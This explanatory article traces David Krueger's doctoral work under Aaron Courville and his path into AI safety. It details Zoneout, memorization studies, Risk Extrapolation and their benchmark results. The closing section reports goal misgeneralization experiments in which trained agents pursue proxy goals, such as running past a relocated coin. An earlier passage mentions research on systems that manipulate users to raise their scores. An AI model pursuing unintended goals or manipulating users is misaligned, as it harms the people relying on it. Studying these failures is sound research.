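# Aaron Courville's supervision of David Krueger and Krueger's path into AI safety

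## Courville, Krueger and the record of the supervision

Aaron Courville is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal. He works on deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from data. According to his institute profile, Mila's *Aaron Courville*, he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, was an early contributor to deep learning and was a founding member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio. He holds a research chair in systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. In April 2025, he succeeded Bengio as scientific director of IVADO, a Montreal research consortium (IVADO, 2025).

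David Krueger is an assistant professor in the same department and Courville's former doctoral student. CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that gave him a chair in 2025, says on its page *David Krueger* that he works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, education, governance and advocacy. Between his two periods in Montreal, he taught at Cambridge and served as a research director at the UK AI Security Institute. In 2023 he initiated the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority and was signed by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that organizes the public against the large-scale risks of AI, and he now campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

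Krueger's doctoral thesis is the best single document for testing two claims that a reader might infer from his and Courville's careers. The first is that Krueger became concerned about AI safety because of what he found, as Courville's doctoral student, about how neural networks fail when their surroundings change. The second is that Courville had some part in Krueger's turn towards safety.

### A cow on a beach

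*AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Krueger, 2021) borrows an example from the vision researcher Sara Beery and colleagues that helps explain the basic terms. A developer trains an image classifier to recognize cows, using photographs taken in pastures. The developer sets aside a random part of the collection, trains on the rest, and then counts correct answers on the part set aside. Generalization is a trained model's performance on data it was not trained on. A lookup table holding every training photograph would score perfectly on those photographs but be useless on new ones, where a good network does far better.

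A random split puts the same pastures in both the training and test sets. Nearly every cow in the test photographs stands on grass too, so a network that detects green backgrounds does as well on the test as one that detects the animal, but it misses a cow photographed on a beach. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is performing well despite that difference. Pasture and beach are two domains, which are sources of data with their own distributions. The grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. Krueger regards some shift as unavoidable in practice. His example is the news, where the words change whenever new people and topics appear.

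In the thesis, Krueger mostly uses "AI alignment" to mean getting an AI system to behave as its user intends. The developer of the cow classifier wanted it to detect cows but got something closer to a detector of cows in fields, and the test score did not reveal the difference. Krueger leaves open exactly what has gone wrong in such a case. The network may have no concept of a cow, or it may have one but apply the label only to cows in their usual surroundings. In the second case, the network would have the concept the user meant and still not behave as the user intended.

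Failing to recognize a cow harms nobody, but Krueger is concerned with existential risk, by which he means human extinction. He argues that without progress in alignment, advanced systems might pursue objectives at odds with human survival. He also holds that a high benchmark score is often good evidence of what a system can do but poor evidence that it will do what people want. In the cow example, though, capability and alignment overlap, since a classifier that ignores the grass is both more capable and better aligned. That overlap makes the history hard to interpret, because a laboratory with no interest in extinction and a student preoccupied with it could write the same paper.

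### Montreal, 2013 to 2021

Krueger discovered deep learning in 2012 through Hinton's online lectures. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, and later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried about extinction when he went. He trained there from 2013 to 2021, earning a master's degree and then a doctorate. His Mila profile, *David Scott Krueger*, lists Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Courville as people he worked with as a graduate student, without specifying the years he worked with each.

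The thesis is dated December 2021. Krueger also took up his Cambridge post that year, but the record doesn't show which came first. The jury page lists Courville as the only *directeur de recherche*, or thesis supervisor. Guillaume Lajoie chaired the jury, Roger Grosse was the external examiner and Jonathan Simon represented the dean. Bengio, whom Krueger had gone to Montreal to study with, was an ordinary member.

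Courville was probably supervising Krueger in practice by 2017, judging by the author lists of Krueger's papers. Both Courville and Bengio are listed on the 2017 memorization study. On another paper from that year, and on joint papers from 2018 and 2021, Courville is the last author and Bengio is not listed. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher who oversaw the work, but authorship conventions are too loose for this to be strong evidence.

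### What Krueger did, by his own account

The thesis consists of a long introduction followed by four published articles. A short discussion chapter precedes each article and opens with a list headed "My Contributions". Krueger is the sole first author of one article and a joint first author of the other three.

Krueger's claim to credit is strongest for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which presents a method for training models that keep working in unfamiliar domains. He writes that he conceived the method and the project, managed the project, proved the theoretical results and did the large majority of the writing. He wrote the code for the first proof-of-concept experiments and ran some of the later ones. He says only that he "helped" plan the experiments. Courville is the last of eight authors.

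*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, which is about how far networks learn by storing individual examples, was more of a group effort, with eleven authors, four of them marked as equal contributors. Krueger conceived the original workshop paper and was its sole first author, and the group then expanded it substantially for a conference. He helped organize the early meetings and define the themes, devised and ran two sets of the experiments and, by his own account, did the largest share of the writing.

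These lists are useful evidence about Krueger but nearly worthless as evidence about Courville. A candidate writes one to show examiners which parts of a joint paper to credit to the candidate, and doesn't have to say which co-authors did the rest. "Helped define the organizing themes" means that somebody else helped too, but that could have been Courville, Bengio, or any of the other authors.

Even a fuller list would leave out much of what a supervisor does, such as talking a student out of a bad project, finding the money for a good one, or objecting to a proof until the student repairs it. A supervisor may also leave the student to work alone. The lists would look the same whether Courville met Krueger every week or twice a year. They do offer some evidence about Risk Extrapolation, because if Krueger conceived it, Courville did not hand him the idea ready-made. But the two could still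 have talked a great deal before Krueger conceived it.

Acknowledgements sometimes show what a supervisor contributed, but the table of contents of Krueger's thesis lists no such section. In his parliamentary testimony, Krueger mentions Hinton and Bengio but not Courville, which is unsurprising in a short statement meant to impress legislators. Mila says only that he worked with Courville in its profile of Krueger.

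### Two groups of papers

Krueger's thesis includes the four articles and also describes three papers that he left out of the thesis proper. He says these three were "directly motivated by AI x-safety", meaning the aim of preventing human extinction. The table lists all seven. The full author lists for the two articles on Bayesian methods come from ServiceNow Research's publications page, *David Krueger*, and the other lists come from the thesis.

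| Paper | Authors | Courville among them? |
|---|---|---|
| **In the thesis** | | |
| A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks (2017) | Arpit, Jastrzębski, Ballas, Krueger, E. Bengio, Kanwal, Maharaj, Fischer, Courville, Y. Bengio, Lacoste-Julien | Yes |
| Bayesian Hypernetworks (2017) | Krueger, Huang, Islam, Turner, Lacoste, Courville | Yes |
| Neural Autoregressive Flows (2018) | Huang, Krueger, Lacoste, Courville | Yes |
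| Risk Extrapolation (2021) | Krueger, Caballero, Jacobsen, A. Zhang, Binas, D. Zhang, Le Priol, Courville | Yes |
| **Directly motivated by existential safety** | | |
| ARCHES | Critch, Krueger | No |
| Reward modelling agenda | Leike and colleagues, Krueger included | Short citation only |
| Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift | Krueger and colleagues | Short citation only |

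ARCHES is a research agenda on existential risk that Krueger wrote with the safety researcher Andrew Critch, without Courville as an author. The reward modelling agenda proposes using human feedback to learn what an AI system should aim at. The paper on hidden incentives tests whether a learning system will manipulate its users when doing so would improve its score. Krueger cites these last two in a shortened form that doesn't show whether Courville was an author, so only ARCHES contrasts clearly with the thesis articles.

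CIFAR lists five of Krueger's publications as relevant to his chair. Courville co-authored only one of them, Risk Extrapolation. The other four appeared after Krueger's thesis, between 2022 and 2024.

The deep learning work in the upper half of the table overlaps with the safety work in the lower half. Krueger says the two Bayesian papers grew out of a safety problem. He had been working on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. A reward written down in advance for every possible situation is easy to get wrong, and a wrong one may produce dangerous behaviour. Krueger's alternative was to let the agent ask a person what a situation is worth when it gets there. Answering takes human labour, so the agent has to estimate how much it would learn from the answer.

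In small simulated worlds, Bayesian methods supplied that estimate by keeping many possible models and weighting each by how well it fit the evidence, whereas ordinary training produces only one. Krueger wanted to do the same with neural networks, and he found the leading approximation too rigid. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* uses one network to turn random noise into the parameters of another, which produces a distribution of plausible networks. The generators in that paper worked poorly when the distribution had several separate peaks. *Neural Autoregressive Flows* replaced them with generators that can in principle approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely.

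Courville co-authored both papers, and Krueger had come to that research through alignment. Courville may have known this and approved, or he may have seen two good papers on probabilistic modelling, which they also are. Krueger insists that safety was not his main reason for choosing any of the four thesis projects.

### Courville on AI safety

The dated parts of Courville's own public record on AI safety are recent. In March 2024, IVADO announced the leaders of its ten research groups, and Courville became a co-leader of the one on machine learning (IVADO, 2024). The tenth group was on safety and alignment, and IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) lists Bengio as a co-leader. Courville takes part in that group's work. IVADO's undated page *AI Safety and Alignment* lists him and his colleague Gauthier Gidel on two projects, one on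 biases in language models and one on the vulnerabilities of AI agents that use the web. Judging by their titles, both projects deal with faults in present systems rather than the risk of extinction.

His more distinctive contribution comes from game theory. ML Anthology's bibliography *Courville, Aaron* includes a 2024 workshop paper, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, with Juan Agustin Duque as first author and Courville as last. It addresses an old problem that arises when two learning agents are each trained to maximize their own reward in a situation where each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both learn to cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. "Opponent shaping" methods try to avoid this by having an agent account for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. For instance, an agent that retaliates against cheating can teach its partner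 that it does better by cooperating.

In *From Conflict to Cooperation*, a talk given on 12 November, Courville (2025) explicitly connected this research to safety. He defined safety as alignment with human interests and rejected a single target of "universal values". People hold many values, some incompatible, and he proposed treating alignment as managing conflict among them. He also discussed what opponent shaping might do for negotiation between language models and for disputes over shared resources.

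None of this can have drawn Krueger into the field. The dated items begin in 2024, more than two years after the thesis, and Krueger says he was worried before he reached Montreal. If either man influenced the other on this subject, these documents are as consistent with Krueger influencing Courville as with the reverse. In ARCHES, Krueger and Critch complained that most technical work deals with one AI system serving one user. They wanted more attention to many systems serving many people, and they avoided the word "alignment" for that case because there may be no correct way to derive a group's preferences from those of its members. Courville's talk starts from a similar dissatisfaction, but anyone who comes to alignment from game theory is likely to start there, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either man persuaded the other.

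## Zoneout and the study of memorization

Krueger and Courville were already co-authors in 2016 on *Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues), which proposed a new regularizer for recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. A regularizer is a change to training meant to improve performance on new data rather than the fit to the training data.

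### Zoneout

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers, one per unit, that summarizes the sequence so far. At each step it applies the same computation to the old state and the new item to produce the next state. Small disturbances in the state can therefore grow exponentially over a long sequence. Zoneout adds noise to the state during training so that the network learns to be less sensitive to them.

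The noise consists of skipped updates. At every step, each unit keeps its previous value with a set probability z and otherwise updates as usual. For a single unit,

hₜ = d × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − d) × uₜ

where hₜ₋₁ is the unit's previous value, uₜ is the value that the ordinary update would give it, and d is a random draw that equals 1 with probability z and 0 otherwise.

If three units hold 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, the ordinary update might change them to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. When d is 1 for the first unit only, that unit keeps its old value, and the new state is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Dropout, an older and widely used regularizer, sets units to zero instead, so applying it to the first unit would give 0, 0.6 and 0.4. After training, the random draws stop and each unit takes the average of its old and updated values, weighted by z. With z at 0.5, the state would be 0.5, 0.15 and 0.45.

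Copying a unit's previous value preserves what it held about earlier items, which setting it to zero would destroy. Copying also helps the network learn from early items. Training traces the final error back through every later step, multiplying by some factor at each one. A factor of 0.9 over 100 steps leaves about 0.00003 of the signal, which is the "vanishing gradient" problem. A copied unit passes the signal back with a factor of exactly 1, while a zeroed unit blocks it. Krueger and colleagues measured these signals after one pass through a training set and found that a larger share reached the early steps with Zoneout than with dropout or no regularizer.

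An anonymous reviewer suggested a check on this explanation. The team drew the pattern of copied units once, at the start of training, and reused it for every example, which kept the copying but removed the noise. The resulting network did worse than one with no regularizer, even on the training data, so better signal flow can't be the whole explanation.

The main experiments used LSTMs, recurrent networks with a separate memory cell for long-term storage. In the best setting for predicting characters, each memory cell kept its previous value half the time and each hidden unit 5% of the time. Penn Treebank is a corpus of a million words, and Text8 is cleaned-up Wikipedia text. Permuted MNIST presents the pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time in a fixed scrambled order. Bits per character and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts the next character or word, so lower is better.

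| Test result | No regularizer | Recurrent dropout | Zoneout | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, bits per character | 1.356 | 1.286 | 1.252 | 1.24 |
| Penn Treebank, word perplexity | 114.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| Text8, bits per character | 1.408 | 1.401 | 1.336 | 1.29 |
| Permuted MNIST, error rate | 10.2% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |

Zoneout beat recurrent dropout on every task, but its word-level score of 77.4 overstates its benefit. It was not competitive on that task as the only regularizer, and the score comes from adding it to a network that already used ordinary dropout between layers and scored 78.4 without Zoneout. On permuted MNIST, combining Zoneout with its best rival, recurrent batch normalization, cut the error to 4.1%, a record at the time. Zoneout's best character-level result on Penn Treebank is 1.252 in the paper's results table but 1.27 in the text.

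Zoneout continued on the subject of Krueger's master's thesis and outperformed methods including the norm stabilizer, which he had published with Memisevic in 2015. Zoneout is not among the four articles in his doctoral thesis, and it has little to do with distribution shift, since the disturbances it guards against arise inside the network and the test data came from the same sources as the training data.

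### Fitting random labels

Regularization traditionally rests on the idea that a model with too much freedom will memorize its training examples instead of learning from them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed that this idea could not explain deep learning. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still learned to give all 50,000 training images their assigned labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than guessing.

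The same network, trained on the real labels with its regularizers switched off, also fit the training set perfectly, but it scored 85.75% on new images. Regularizers raised that to about 89%, a useful gain, but the network had learned to classify new images without them. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels.

Classical theory limits the gap between training and test performance by how flexible the model is. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is how well the model can fit random labels. Here it is near its maximum, so the theory guarantees nothing. The network and training procedure were the same in both runs, yet the gap was about 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones, so the difference must have something to do with the data. Theorists are still working on this puzzle, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's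 razor* (2026) examines how a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless.

### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks that can memorize noise also memorize real data. Using CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits, they compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on either random labels or random pixels. They had no formal definition of memorization, and took it to be whatever networks do when trained on noise.

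In the first experiment, which Krueger devised, the team looked for easy examples. A network that purely memorizes should learn all examples equally well, while one that relies on shared patterns should learn typical examples more easily. The team trained a network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong. With random pixels, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The results for random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network found some shared patterns even there, perhaps because the images were still real.

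A second test measured loss-sensitivity, which is how much the network's later error changes when the pixels of one earlier training example change slightly, averaged over training. Only a few examples had high values with real data, while almost all did with random data. The test used only 1,000 shrunken digits and a network with two layers of 16 units. Krueger also varied the size of the network. On MNIST with noisy examples mixed in, larger networks did best on clean validation data, the opposite of what the traditional view predicts. The team guessed that spare capacity let the network store the noise without disturbing what it had learned from the real digits.

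To follow the order of learning, the team needed a measure of how complicated a network's decisions are. They used the critical sample ratio. Write f(x) for the network's scores for each class on an image x. The image is a critical sample if there is a point x̂ such that

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r and argmax f(x) ≠ argmax f(x̂)

An image is a critical sample if altering each pixel by no more than r can change the class the network predicts, regardless of the true label. The ratio is the share of images in the set that are critical samples. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes, as they would if the network had divided the space into many small regions. With r at 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the changes are invisible to people. The team searched for the altered images, x̂, with an approximate method that can miss some, so the measured ratio is, if anything, too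 low.

The critical sample ratio rose gradually during training and was higher for noise than for real data. The best evidence about the order of learning came from training sets in which 20% to 80% of the examples were noise. When the noise consisted of random labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fit most of its training set. Accuracy then fell as the network fit the wrong labels, and the critical sample ratio rose sharply. The early peak would be unexpected if the network stored examples indiscriminately.

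Zhang and colleagues had argued that regularizers are not the main reason networks generalize. Arpit and colleagues found that regularizers can nevertheless hold back memorization. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones, using a range of strengths for each regularizer. Dropout was the most effective at reducing the fit to random labels without hurting accuracy on real images, especially in combination with training on deliberately altered images. (Zoneout was not in the comparison, since these networks were not recurrent.)

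The team concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. In his thesis, Krueger draws the practical lesson that stopping training early helps more when some labels are wrong than when there are no wrong labels to memorize. He also argues there that the work matters for alignment, whereas the 2017 paper addresses the puzzle about generalization.

The evidence came from two small image collections, and the paper leaves open why networks find solutions that generalize. A simple pattern can also be the wrong one to learn, as with the grass behind the cows.

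### A definition for single examples

Treating memorization as behaviour on noise gives no way to say whether a network has memorized a particular real photograph. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a definition that does. (This is the Zhang of the random-label experiments.) For a training procedure A, a training set S and an example i with image xᵢ and label yᵢ,

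mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without i]

Suppose the training set has one photograph of a cow on a beach. If networks trained with it label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, its score is the difference, 0.75. A photograph of a cow in a pasture would score near zero, because networks can learn the right label from the other pasture photographs. A mislabelled photograph would score high, like the cow on the beach.

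That similarity is central to their theory. Real data contain many rare cases, and a network may need to memorize its only training image of a cow on a beach to recognize another. But it can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mistake, so it has to memorize both. To test this, they trained 2,000 ImageNet models on random 70% subsets of the data. About 32% of the training examples had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

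Feldman and Zhang read the 2017 paper to mean that memorization isn't necessary for learning. They object that even the regularized networks in those experiments fit many of the random labels, and fit the real training data almost perfectly. The objection is good, but it doesn't contradict the finding about order, because a network can learn the common patterns first and still need to memorize the rare cases later.

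### Language models

Some language models do learn in the order described in 2017, with general patterns first and exceptions later. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), researchers trained models on arithmetic that included wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of the sums they had seen only with a wrong answer, and they learned the wrong answers later.

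Other experiments found the reverse order. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Smaller models that could learn the task generalized at once, while larger ones memorized the training examples first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye explain the delay by the relative speeds of memorizing and generalizing. Larger models memorize faster, and the delay begins at roughly the size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing.

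*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of open models, through training on ordinary text. Much of the memorization happened before the models' scores on a grammar test first levelled off, at around step 10,000. Learning patterns before memorizing is therefore not a general rule for language models. This doesn't contradict the 2017 result outright, because a memorized sentence, unlike a random label, also follows the patterns of the language.

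Models also have a limited capacity to memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalize from, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, a small fraction of the roughly 7 terabytes of text that developers use to train such models.

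Repetition strongly affects what a model memorizes. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times. Models memorized them less when the rest of the training data was larger, and bigger models needed fewer repetitions to memorize them. Memorization of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. A model could also learn the answers to inserted test questions without getting better at similar ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a similar effect of repetition in a model called Comma. Given the start of a passage that occurred once in its training data, Comma reproduced the continuation 0.9% of the time. For passages that occurred ten times or more, the rate was 48.5%, though this is based on only 26 prompts.

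In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from its first few words.

Researchers disagree about when such output proves memorization. Morris and colleagues argue that it need not, since a model can produce the answer to a sum it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that it can, given a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. Their test resembles Feldman and Zhang's definition, but it compares different texts instead of retraining the model. They tested OLMo 2 32B on ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages (a token is a word or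 part of one). The model reproduced 7.54% of those in its training data and about 1.84% of those outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable text. With 50-token continuations, it reproduced almost none of the outside text.

The same comparison shows that a model can memorize text it would almost never produce. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it was likely to produce only 12.3% of the book verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

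## Risk Extrapolation and goals that fail to generalize

Unlike Zoneout, Risk Extrapolation (REx) is meant for cases like the cow on the beach, where a model is used in a new domain. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues presented it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a 2020 preprint that became a conference paper in 2021. They assumed that a new domain will differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from each other, but more strongly. A model that does slightly worse in one training domain than in another may therefore do far worse in a new one. To prevent this, REx trains the model to do equally well in all the training domains.

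### Equal risk across domains

A model's risk on a domain here means its average loss on that domain, not existential risk. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and minimizes the average loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimizes the largest of the training domains' risks. This protects the model against any mixture of those domains, because the risk on a mixture can't exceed the risk on its hardest domain.

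REx also prepares the model for domains outside those mixtures. With m training domains and risks R₁ to Rₘ, its minimax form (MM-REx) minimizes

max Σ λₑRₑ = (1 − m × λₘᵢₙ) × max Rₑ + λₘᵢₙ × Σ Rₑ

The maximum on the left is over the weights λₑ, which must sum to 1 and can't fall below λₘᵢₙ. Setting λₘᵢₙ to 0 gives DRO. With a negative value, the calculation can subtract some of the easier domains and add more of the hardest one, producing an imaginary domain that is harder still. Some of these domains could not exist, since the subtraction can give certain examples a negative probability. As λₘᵢₙ falls, the penalty for differences between the training risks grows, until only equal risks are acceptable.

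The variance form (V-REx) minimizes

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β × Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

With β at 0, this is ordinary training on domains of equal size, and a larger β penalizes differences between the risks more heavily. The team found this form simpler, more stable and more effective. Either form may make a model worse on its best domain, since raising the lowest risk is one way to make the risks equal.

### Colour and shape

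The team's main example was Colored MNIST, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues had built to test a rival method. Its handwritten digits fall into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and are coloured red or green. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain, where the association is reversed.

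The table uses error rates as risks and compares a model that uses only colour with one that uses only shape. Each training method selects the model with the lower score.

| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Error in first training domain | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Error in second training domain | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Error in test domain | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| ERM score (average training error) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
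| DRO score (worst training error) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| MM-REx score, λₘᵢₙ = −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| V-REx score, β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

ERM and DRO both select the colour model. Under V-REx, that model scores 0.30 + 0.0025β, because its two risks add up to 0.30 and each lies 0.05 from their mean. The shape model scores 0.50 for any β, so V-REx selects it once β exceeds 0.20 ÷ 0.0025, or 80. This threshold applies only to the simplified example, because a real network trains on a smoother loss than the error rate and can combine colour with shape.

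The test domain fits the extrapolation assumption exactly. With weights of 8 on the first training domain and −7 on the second, the colour model's error is 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which matches its test error.

Arjovsky's method, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Its practical version, which *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) uses as a baseline, adds to the training risks a penalty for how far the shared classifier is from each domain's best one. A classifier that relies on colour should be 80% confident in the first training domain and 90% in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. One that relies on shape should be 75% confident in every domain. REx compares only the risks, without checking whether the classifier is the best one for each domain.

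In the experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain, IRM 66.9% and MM-REx 66.1%. The best achievable score was 75%. ERM scored 17.1% and DRO 22.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because both had learned to rely on colour. V-REx's lead over IRM is smaller than the uncertainty in IRM's score (±2.5 points). The paper's table also marks results obtained by tuning on the test set, which a developer could not do for an unknown domain.

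The timing of the penalty mattered a great deal. If it became strong too early, the network settled on a constant answer because it had not yet learned any useful features. Once the network had begun to memorize its training examples, its risks were all close to zero and so nearly equal, which left a late penalty little to act on. The best time was around the start of memorization. This fits the finding of Arpit and colleagues, in a study Krueger helped write, that networks learn patterns before they memorize. The REx paper cites Zhang and colleagues, not that study, on networks' capacity to memorize.

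### When equal risks help

REx has a clearer advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label stays the same, as in a domain with unusually many 1s and 2s. IRM has nothing to correct there, whereas REx pushes the model to improve wherever its risk is highest. The team made three versions of Colored MNIST, with imbalanced classes, digits or shades of colour, and V-REx beat IRM on all three.

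To check whether bad settings explained IRM's poor results, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, IRM never did better than guessing. V-REx sometimes did, but it was hard to get working, and only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its runs succeeded in the cases the paper reports.

Equal risks can also identify what causes the label, under three conditions:

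- The model can observe all the direct causes of the label.
- The domains differ through interventions on the inputs, and nothing interferes with the label itself.
- The label is equally hard to predict for every input.

The team proved that, for linear models, three interventions on each input are enough to detect a wrong weight, where each intervention sets the input to a different fixed value. If the model gives an input the wrong weight, its risk is a quadratic function of that value. A quadratic can match a given risk at no more than two values, so the risk can't be the same under all three interventions. A second theorem covers arbitrary models but needs infinitely many domains, and the team offered it only for insight.

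REx can fail badly when the label is noisier in some domains than in others. Suppose X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The right model predicts Y from X₁, but its risk is higher in domains where Y is noisier. A model that predicts Y from X₂ has the same risk in every domain, because X₂ already contains the noise in Y. REx therefore selects the second model, which relies on an effect of Y instead of a cause. In one simulation of this kind, the squared error in the weights on such effects was 19.15 for REx and 0.10 for IRM.

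### The benchmark results

The main criticism of REx is that it seldom beats ordinary training on tasks that its developers did not design. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed in 2020 and found that no specialized method reliably outperformed ERM. Krueger's team ran V-REx on the four datasets in the suite that required the least compute and took the other scores from the DomainBed paper.

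| Accuracy | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The first row is the most damaging, because Colored MNIST was the method's showcase. The 52.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier 68.7%, since DomainBed averages over different choices of test domain. But under DomainBed's rules, the team also had to choose settings using data from the training domains, where a model that relies on colour looks best. A developer who knows nothing about the next domain has the same problem choosing settings.

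Krueger concedes much of this in his thesis. He writes that invariant prediction, the attempt to rely only on relationships that hold across domains, had seen "limited success" in the roughly two years since IRM, with one notable exception. He still argues that a large and diverse dataset will not solve the problem by itself. If nearly all the data came from the two Colored MNIST training domains, ERM would learn to use colour even if the rest covered every other possibility.

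In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) offer an explanation for the mixed results. A spurious feature may be unrelated to the label, be caused by it, share a cause with it, or correlate with it because of how the data was selected. They prove that no single fixed constraint on a model is right for all of these cases, and they treat V-REx and IRM as two ways of imposing the same constraint. When they changed both the colour and the rotation of digits, IRM's accuracy fell to 39.6%, while their own method, which chooses its constraint case by case, reached 54.1%. But their method requires information about how each spurious feature relates to the label, and REx does not.

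Average scores may also be the wrong test for a method meant to prevent bad failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that average scores can mislead, though its own method beats ERM on them. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) used a stricter test, which required a method to recognize at least 90% of the examples of every class. The standard methods, including V-REx and ERM, still failed it in most unfamiliar domains.

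In 2026, researchers still use REx, mostly as a point of comparison. *EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for inferring emotions from phone and wearable data, includes V-REx among its standard methods. *RMBRec* (2026) describes a recommender system that uses REx because it performed best of three similar penalties. The theoretical analysis in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) implies that if all domains start out equally hard, the V-REx penalty does little to stop a model from picking up a spurious feature, and restrains the feature only once it has gained some weight.

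### The agent that ran past the coin

Krueger's later work on goal misgeneralization concerns agents, whereas the REx paper mostly studied classifiers. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may become incompetent, or it may remain competent but pursue a goal other than the intended one. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. Krueger joined after the first preprint and is the last author of the 2022 conference version.

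Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It still collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

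The coin had always stood beside the wall, so the agent might have learned either to run right or to run to the wall. To find out which, the team made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals.

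Other agents learned other substitutes:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. At Krueger's suggestion, the team varied the size of the area in which the cheese could appear during training. The agent relied on location until that area was quite large.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
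- An agent rewarded for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half.

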